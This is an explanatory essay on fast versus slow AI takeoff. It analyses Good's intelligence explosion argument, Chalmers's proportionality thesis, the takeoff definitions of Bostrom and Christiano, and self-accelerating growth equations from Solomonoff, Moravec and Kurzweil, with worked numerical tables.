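# Fast or slow takeoff: Good's intelligence explosion and models of economic growth

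## Good's 1965 argument and the growth terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again, until they far surpass human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. It is now central to a dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Some writers expect takeoff to last days or months, others decades, and they disagree about how abruptly it would begin. Economists and AI forecasters have tried to make the dispute tractable with growth equations, many of which depend on a step that Good left unstated.

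### Good and the ultraintelligent machine

The Oxford Dictionary of National Biography calls Irving John Good (1916–2009) a "statistician and applied philosopher" (Cox's *Good, Irving John [Jack]* (2013)). He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941, then joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing. Stanley Kubrick sought his advice in the 1960s for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*.

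Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes that remark and traces Good's mechanism for an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper. Later writers cite the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that monograph is a theory of how networks of neurons store memories and meanings. Good discusses the explosion in one paragraph near the beginning and a few lines of the conclusions.

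Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines". He concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He adds that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition determines whether people could leave inventing to the machine. On Good's reasoning, the explosion would follow even if the machine were not docile.

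Good expected the first machine to be a very large artificial neural network, taught like a child by positive and negative reinforcement. At $10 per artificial neuron, he estimated, simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion. To estimate the machine's value, he borrowed a figure of at least £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world and multiplied it by a million, calling the result a "megakeynes". He was unsure whether this value was positive or negative, because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He thought funders would offer at most a millikeynes (£100 million), and that even this might be hard to raise before the machine was built.

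Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. Both forecasts failed, but they were about when people could build the machine, which leaves open what it would do once it existed.

### The premises, stated and unstated

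Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore designs better machines than people can, and so better machines than itself.
4. Each new machine repeats the step.
5. The gains from one machine to the next do not shrink away.
6. Machine intelligence therefore grows until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

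The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the step from a machine that can design better machines than people can to one that can design a machine better than itself. If people designed the first machine, it lies within the range of what people can design, and a designer who surpasses people can go beyond that range. The argument still has a gap, because Good compares the machine with any single person, while its builders would be a large team drawing on decades of other people's work. A machine could beat each of them individually and still fall short of all of them together. Good's 1962 essay gives a partial answer, which is that machines could link up and act as one, whereas human committees have to communicate "via the slow medium of speech".

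Repetition is also an assumption, though an easier one to grant. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good never states the premise that the gains do not shrink away. The 1965 passage goes straight from "could design even better machines" to "unquestionably", but each machine could improve on the last by less and less, so that the sequence levels off a little above its starting point. Good did consider a related possibility in the 1962 essay, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he called it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. In a note he also raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would run into insuperable problems of organisation, then set it aside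 in favour of other explanations for why people are not cleverer. One of the volume's editors added a bracketed comment to the essay that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway on them.

Good comes closest to defending the missing premise in his remarks on cost. He thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In 1962 he had supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton would need only a "small percentage increase in cost" over one with that of an ordinary baby. If extra intelligence cost that little just above the human level, early gains would be large. He gives no calculation for either figure, and neither bears on what happens many machines later.

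The 1965 passage also contains no rate, since Good does not say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. In 1962 he had written of "giant strides every month" and explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, but he did not say how much faster.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010) states the missing premise explicitly in *The Singularity*. He starts with a machine only somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human and asks whether it would lead to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. The repeated step must therefore raise intelligence further than in Good's version, where the first machine already far surpasses every human.

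What carries the argument up, on his analysis, is a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. More formally, let G(x) measure the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest intelligence of any system that x can create. The thesis requires that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

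G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people, at level G₀, can build a machine at level δ × G₀, with δ greater than 1. That machine exceeds its makers by a factor of δ, so by the thesis the best machine it can design exceeds the best they can design by at least the same factor. The second machine is then at δ² × G₀ or higher, and the nth at δⁿ × G₀ or higher.

With δ = 1.1, each machine is 10% better than its maker. Three rounds give 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331, a third above the start. Eight rounds more than double the starting level, 49 multiply it by more than a hundred, and enough rounds will reach any level. Chalmers contrasts this with a sequence in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Three rounds give 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025, or about 18% above the start, and all the later rounds together add only about three percentage points, so the sequence converges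 at about 21%. In both sequences every machine is better than the one before it, as Good's stated premises require, but only the first grows without limit.

Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If they fall as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, the total still grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. But doubling the starting level then takes more than 600 rounds, which is too gradual to call an explosion. Good's conclusion needs gains that stay large enough for long enough, and the idea of self-improvement alone does not establish that they will.

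Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only within one class of designs and for a limited number of rounds, perhaps a hundred. He sees three ways it could still fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks the process is more likely to stop because people or the machines lack motivation.

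His case for the thesis rests mainly on differences between humans. He argues that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person on any broad scale, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. If anything, a 10% increase in ability might therefore lead to a next-generation gain of well over 10%. The example does show that small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. But it compares only two kinds of designer at one moment, and the computer Turing designed did not go on to design a more capable designer. The example doesn't show whether the ratio would hold over dozens of rounds as the problems become harder.

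Another difficulty, which Chalmers acknowledges, is that the size of the gains depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three machines score 100, 110 and 121 on a test, each gain is 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, so the percentage gains are small and falling. The thesis is therefore meaningful only for a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, or for something researchers can measure directly, such as programming ability.

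In 2012 Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article in a reply also titled *The Singularity*. In one of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next in line only if it beats its maker by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but he must then show that a next machine of this kind will always exist. Chalmers conceded that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the "structure of intelligence space", and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on either.

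He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who defined a superteacher as someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, probably because proportionality fails: a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit anyway. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone cannot establish an explosion. A defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant respect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later attempted a defence along these lines.

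### Growth rates, returns and elasticity

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, and a doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. British output per head rose from $5,441 in 1930 to $11,294 in 1972 (in 1990 dollars), according to historical figures cited in IPPR's *Keynes and our grandchildren*. It slightly more than doubled in 42 years, growing by an average of about 1.75% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, which is 40 years at 1.75% and seven years at 10%.

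Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth accelerates, in the sense relevant to takeoff, when the growth rate rises and doubling times get shorter. An economy that grows at 2% a year for a thousand years therefore grows exponentially without accelerating. People often use "exponential" to mean "accelerating" because the amounts added keep getting bigger, but discussions of takeoff need to distinguish the two.

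Chalmers's steady 10% gains produce exponential growth per round, but growth per year depends on how long each round takes. At one round a year, the hundredfold improvement needs 49 years, and at one round a week it needs less than one. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could occur without the other. In a speed explosion, the designers run on the computers they improve, and computing speed doubles with every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would intervene well before that.

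Returns describe how output responds to input. If ten researchers make ten discoveries a year and twenty make twenty, returns are constant. If twenty make fourteen, returns are diminishing, and if they make twenty-five, returns are increasing. Elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in one input. When doubling the researchers raises discoveries from ten to fourteen, the elasticity is about 0.5, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to constant returns.

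The proportionality thesis is a claim about an elasticity. The input is the designer's intelligence, the output is the intelligence of the best machine it can design, and the thesis requires an elasticity of at least 1. Chalmers's halving sequence corresponds closely to an elasticity of 0.5. If the first gain multiplies intelligence by 1.1 and the elasticity stays at some value e, the second gain is a factor of 1.1 to the power e, the third a factor of 1.1 to the power e², and so on. For e below 1 the total approaches 1.1 to the power 1/(1 − e), which for e = 0.5 is 1.1² = 1.21, the same 21% as before. Other values give very different results, each shown here as a multiple of the starting level:

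| Elasticity | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 25 rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.86 | 2.42 | 2.59 |
| 1.0 | 1.33 | 2.59 | 10.8 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.37 | 4.57 | about 11,800 | none |

After three rounds, an observer with imperfect measurements could easily mistake one of the four cases for another. After 25 rounds, the results for elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by a factor of nearly 5,000. A small error in estimating an elasticity near 1 can therefore greatly change the long-run forecast, and the first few rounds of improvement are a poor guide to where the process is heading. The table also assumes that the elasticity never changes, which is a strong assumption for machines that nobody has yet built.

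### An intelligence explosion is not an economic boom

Good's thesis concerns machine intelligence, which feeds its own growth as machines design better machines. A general speedup of the economy is a different claim, although writers have used the word "singularity" for both. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks a singularity hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and a claim that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is intelligence in Good's thesis and output in an economic singularity.

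The economist Robin Hanson argues for the economic kind in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Machine intelligence at roughly the human level would be enough to cause it, even if the machines never designed anything cleverer than themselves. An economy that could manufacture workers as it manufactures other goods might grow much faster just by doing so. Conversely, machines could improve one another rapidly inside a few laboratories for some time before this affected national output.

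An equation for world output applies to Good's intelligence explosion only if a further argument links output to the design of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, agrees with the researcher Anders Sandberg that several authors had written formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth, but very few had tried to formalize Good's thesis.

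## What counts as a fast or a slow takeoff

Writers on takeoff use "fast" and "slow" to describe different things. Some measure how long it takes to get from human-level machines to superintelligence, while others measure how quickly world output grows along the way. They also differ over whether one project takes off or the whole economy does. The same events can therefore be slow by one measure and fast by another.

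### Bostrom's measure: elapsed time

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level general machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, describes a milestone along the way that Bostrom calls crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

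The length of a takeoff depends on where the measurement starts. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He expects this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Bostrom starts measuring at human-level AI, roughly where Davidson stops, so Davidson's three years don't count toward the length of a takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

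### Christiano's measure: world output

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. In his *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Suppose world output starts at 100 and grows ever faster for seven years:

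| Year | Growth | Output at end of year | Multiple of output four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 108 | |
| 2 | 13% | 122 | |
| 3 | 20% | 146 | |
| 4 | 30% | 190 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 45% | 276 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 70% | 469 | 3.85 |
| 7 | 110% | 986 | 6.73 |

Output almost doubles in years 1 to 4, then more than doubles in years 2 to 5. That four-year interval ends a full year before year 7, the first calendar year in which output doubles, so this takeoff is slow.

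Now suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 110% in the fourth. It rises from 100 to 109, then to 229. Output more than doubles over the four years, but that interval includes the one-year doubling rather than preceding it, so this takeoff is fast. Both paths end with 110% growth, but they differ in whether the economy had already been transformed by then, which is what Christiano wanted to know.

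Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would be faster than any growth in economic history. At 3% a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, and it has never come close to doubling in any four-year period on record. Christiano also scales the test to other lengths, so that, for example, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the scaled test to estimates of past world output and finds two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not among the exceptions, so it counts as slow by this standard.

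The test doesn't classify growth as a fast or slow takeoff if output never doubles in either interval. Growth that rose to 15% a year and stayed there would be revolutionary, but it would multiply output by only 1.75 in four years. This possibility makes the forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, harder to interpret. In April 2025 its users gave a 57% chance of a slow takeoff on the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), which specifies a one-year doubling as the alternative. Yet a page archived that October shows only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050, on WilliamKiely's question *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020). Any one-year doubling also makes output double over a four-year interval, barring a slump, so the 43% should cover both fast and slow takeoffs. Different people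 answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. But the 57% makes most sense as a forecast of which doubling would come first if either happened, so it is poor evidence that a slow takeoff will happen by 2050.

### Local and global takeoff

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", from accelerating change to a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future. It also distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off in capability, from a global one, in which the whole economy does. It treats speed separately, as depending on whether computers, hardware development, human activity or history sets the pace.

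Discussions of takeoff often merge its speed with how widely it is spread. Christiano's post opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, labelled "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. But a takeoff could also be slow and local, if one company pulled steadily ahead of the rest of the world over twenty years, or fast and global, if hundreds of companies adopted the same new method at once and doubled world output within a year.

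### Four properties of a growth curve

"Fast" can also refer to a high growth rate, a rising growth rate, a sudden jump or a finite-time singularity. An economy that grows at a steady 110% a year has a high growth rate that isn't rising. If growth instead starts at 2% a year and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, it reaches only 7% after fifty years.

A sudden jump is a large departure from the previous trend within a short time. Either the level or the growth rate may jump. The level jumps if output rises 30% in a month and then grows at 3% again, while the growth rate jumps in the path from 3% to 110%. Observers may also see a jump when progress is steady. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises linearly with time t, as a + bt. People are poor at distinguishing between minds well below their own level, so the intelligence they perceive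 might grow like e^(a + bt). Machines would then seem stuck at a low level for years before shooting past people, even though they had been improving at a constant rate.

An equation has a finite-time singularity if its solution goes to infinity at a definite date. A rising growth rate is not enough to produce one. If growth starts at 3% a year and gains one percentage point with every doubling, the doublings take about 23 years, then 17.5, then 14. These times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so the curve never reaches infinity.

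Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate several terms that writers on AI tend to conflate. They avoid resting their analysis on "recursive self-improvement" itself, because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement and others only to one that has fully automated the process. Their definitions, in paraphrase, are:

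| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Whether anything accelerates |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies replace the researchers, and whether progress accelerates |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
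| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Whether economic output accelerates too |

Their definition of an "intelligence explosion" is much stricter than Good's, which only requires machines to leave human intelligence far behind. No physical system could meet the stricter definition, so showing that AI will not meet it would not refute Good.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a more useful definition, but a graph of AI progress can't show it directly, because the definition concerns what would happen with inputs such as chips and researchers held fixed. If progress speeds up while companies triple their chips and hire thousands of researchers, the extra inputs might explain all of the speedup.

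Such an acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and their example is an AI that improves only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses 50 units of computing, even cutting one to zero lowers the total only from 100 to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. A growth spurt might count as self-sustaining acceleration for a while and still end far short of superintelligence.

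Forecasters have also used a threshold for the pace of AI progress. In its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked about a more than threefold rise in that pace. At three times the pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study's median estimates of the probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029, measured by computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The estimates were 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The pace would meet METR's threshold even if it tripled and then held steady.

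### Where the measures disagree

If a machine went from human level to superintelligence in three days while world output kept growing at 3%, this would be a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but by Christiano's test no takeoff would have happened yet, because output would not have doubled. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deals with such cases by separating capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI improves, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most paid work.

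Even scenarios that economists regard as extreme can fall short of Christiano's threshold. The "extreme change" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030, which would be an extraordinary boom but well short of a doubling.

The test can also call a takeoff fast when nothing abrupt has happened to the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and yet remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it dominates. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when this happens if AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The answer depends on whether AI output grows more or less than about threefold a year. With human output fixed at 100, the two sides of that line look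 like this:

| Year | AI output, tripling yearly | Total | AI output, growing tenfold yearly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 1.25 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

Total output doubles in year 5 in both cases. If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the previous four years. Growth of 1% a year in human output would complete that doubling, making the takeoff slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only an eighth over those four years, and the takeoff is fast. In both cases AI output grows at a constant rate, with no jump or acceleration.

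An economy that comes to double every year without any sudden event, like the seven-year path above, has a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If machines went from human level to radical superintelligence during those seven years, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate, and most people living through it would probably call it terrifyingly fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people will misread "slow" as meaning that powerful AI is further off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. An online textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, avoids the confusion by treating speed and continuity as separate properties.

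One firm might also pull ahead quickly while the world economy grows at its usual pace. Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by 81, though the essay warns against projecting the rate forward. One company's growth would barely change world output, so Christiano's test would miss a local takeoff at this stage. But revenue is also weak evidence of a local takeoff, because a company can win customers from its rivals without pulling ahead of them in capability.

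Cunningham and colleagues note that their feedback equations can describe a single firm as well as a whole economy. In a firm, better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data, which make the AI better. They consider it self-evident that this already happens. It is less clear whether such a loop could carry one firm far beyond the rest of the world. In a 2008 essay that opens his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes sets of tools that help improve one another and sometimes advance together very quickly, but he thinks these bursts usually end soon. Most firms are also a long way from Bostrom's crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only about 0.05% faster.

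### Which disputes are about words

If two people had the same year-by-year record of AI capabilities, world output and each developer's position, and still disagreed about whether takeoff was fast, they would be disagreeing about words. Disputes over whether the seven-year path should be called "slow", or whether an intelligence explosion has to involve infinity, are verbal in this sense.

Christiano's main claim is that someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence before anyone builds the full version, and that the worse version would already transform the economy. If instead AI has little economic use until it crosses some threshold, output should stay near its old trend until then. The two views therefore predict different growth in the years just before the most powerful systems arrive.

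Two other factual questions are whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, and whether one developer could leave the others behind. The answer to one question need not determine the answer to another, so someone could consistently expect AI capabilities to accelerate within a few years, economic output to accelerate a decade later, and several companies to stay roughly level with one another throughout.

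## Formulas for growth that feeds on itself

Whether progress keeps accelerating when outside inputs stay fixed depends on how strongly each gain contributes to the next. A simple equation describes this feedback with two constants. If X is the level of a technology, then

rate of change of X = g × X^φ.

The constant g sets the pace, and the growth exponent φ (phi) sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling X multiplies its rate of change by 2^φ. *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (Hakenes and Irmen, 2005) solves this equation for a society's stock of knowledge, and Sandberg finds the same behaviour in several models of machine progress.

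### Below, at and above an exponent of 1

Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, g × X^(φ − 1). As X rises, the growth rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

To solve the equation when φ is not 1, note that the quantity X^(1 − φ) changes at the constant rate (1 − φ)g. Starting from X₀, it therefore follows a straight line:

X^(1 − φ) = X₀^(1 − φ) + (1 − φ) × g × t.

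With φ below 1, the line slopes upward and X grows without limit, though ever more slowly in percentage terms. With φ equal to 1, the solution is the exponential X₀ × e^(gt). With φ above 1, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of X, and the line slopes downward. It reaches zero at a definite date, when X becomes infinite:

t* = 1 / ((φ − 1) × g × X₀^(φ − 1)).

Since g × X₀^(φ − 1) is the initial growth rate, the time to the singularity is simply 1 divided by (φ − 1) times that rate. If X starts at 1 and grows at 5% a year, compounded continuously, an exponent of 1.5 puts the singularity 1/(0.5 × 0.05) = 40 years away. The three cases then run as follows:

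| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With φ = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years because each takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9. With φ = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before (16.6 years, then 23.4, then 33.1), so their total time has no limit.

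The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then showed that any exponent above 1 produces one, and that an exponent closer to 1 only delays it. With φ = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate of 5%, the singularity is 2,000 years away. After a century, X has grown 169-fold, compared with 148-fold under pure exponential growth, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

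### Solomonoff's growing research community

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science about as well as people. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and set it to 1 at the start. The number of people stays fixed, while money spent at a rate R buys machines. Each dollar buys an amount of computing x, which also starts at 1. Two equations link them:

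- rate of change of c = R × x
- growth rate of x = A × c

The first means the community grows by however much computing the money buys. The second means computing per dollar improves faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff assumed that the original community would double x every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would double it in two years.

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves one equation for the community:

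rate of change of c = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the community grows with an exponent of 2, so it becomes infinite at a finite date. R = 1 means that each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Integrating the equation gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, but these differences of roughly six weeks don't affect Solomonoff's argument.

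Spending has surprisingly little effect on when the singularity arrives. Cutting spending a hundredfold only delays it from 4.5 years to 21.4, because the human researchers alone make computing ten times cheaper about every 13 years. A tenfold smaller budget can therefore delay the singularity by at most about 13 years.

Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, the 10,000 machines needed to match the human community would cost $100 billion, but forty years of falling prices would cut this to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then mean R = 0.1 and a singularity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s, provided that someone had also worked out how to program the machines. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. By his equation, it takes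 5.3 years to double, 9.8 to grow tenfold and 10.9 to grow a hundredfold. His forecast of hundredfold growth therefore requires the equation to hold until about six weeks before the singularity, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

The result depends on the assumption in the second equation that each doubling of x takes the same amount of research as the last. If x doubled every four years regardless of how many researchers there were, the community would grow exponentially. Growth would also be exponential if more researchers sped things up but each doubling took twice as much work as the one before. The rate of change of x would then be A × c, while the rate of change of c would still be R × x, and these equations give only exponential growth in the long run. Solomonoff thought that technologies already in sight could cut costs by several more powers of ten. Beyond that,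 he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

### Moravec's computers that speed their own design

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) replaces the growing community with faster machines. In its model, W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed. Each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W in suitable units. If a fixed number of people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computer power.

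If computers do all the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, the rate of change of W is V. The rate of change of V is then V², an exponent of 2 again, and V goes to infinity. Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually add more. The rate of change of W is then 1 + V, and the solution, with the singularity at time zero, is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

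On this curve, the singularity comes with very little warning. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Ten years before the singularity, computers contribute only about 3% as much as people do, so speed grows 3% faster than it would with people alone. Four years before, they contribute a third as much, and two years before, they match the human contribution. In this model, the singularity always comes exactly one doubling time, at the rate for people working alone, after computers match the human contribution.

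Moravec assumed V = e^W because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, for example, and a better chip design might double the computation a machine can do. But he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge also makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. His equations still produced a singularity when V was e to the square root of W, and even when it was only W².

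He justified the W² case by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If people also keep contributing at a steady pace, knowledge follows W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. He got an ordinary exponential only when he reduced the link to V = W. The result therefore depends on whether computing power rises more than in proportion to knowledge, a much weaker requirement than V = e^W. All these versions also assume that research speeds up in step with computers and that experiments and factories don't slow it down.

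### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted a model of growth that accelerates without a singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books, he begins with Moravec's final case, in which computer power is proportional to knowledge and the rate of change of knowledge is proportional to computer power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then multiplies the rate of change of knowledge by N, the resources society devotes to computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially.

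The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially. Suppose knowledge starts growing at 5% a year and resources double every ten years. The growth rate then reaches 10% after ten years, 20% after twenty and 80% after forty. By then knowledge has grown about 50,000-fold, but it remains finite at every date. Kurzweil thought such a double exponential matched the record of computing. By his figures, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around mid-century and every year by 2005.

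In this model the acceleration comes entirely from N, which grows at a steady rate independent of knowledge. Sandberg questions this, since more knowledge should also enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. If N rose with knowledge even as weakly as W^0.1, the rate of change of knowledge would be proportional to W^1.1, and the singularity would return. Kurzweil avoids it by leaving this feedback out of his equations, which looks odd because he attributes economic growth to the growing power of technology in his own appendix.

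### Between exponential and singular growth

Kurzweil also derived a double exponential without assuming outside resources. He argued that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its value to all n users grows as n × log n. Applying this to knowledge, he added W × log W to its rate of change. Moravec had solved the equation in 2003. If X starts at 1 and its rate of change is X × (1 + log X), then X = e^(e^t − 1), which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. If the factor (1 + log X) is squared, X again has a singularity, reaching infinity at a finite date.

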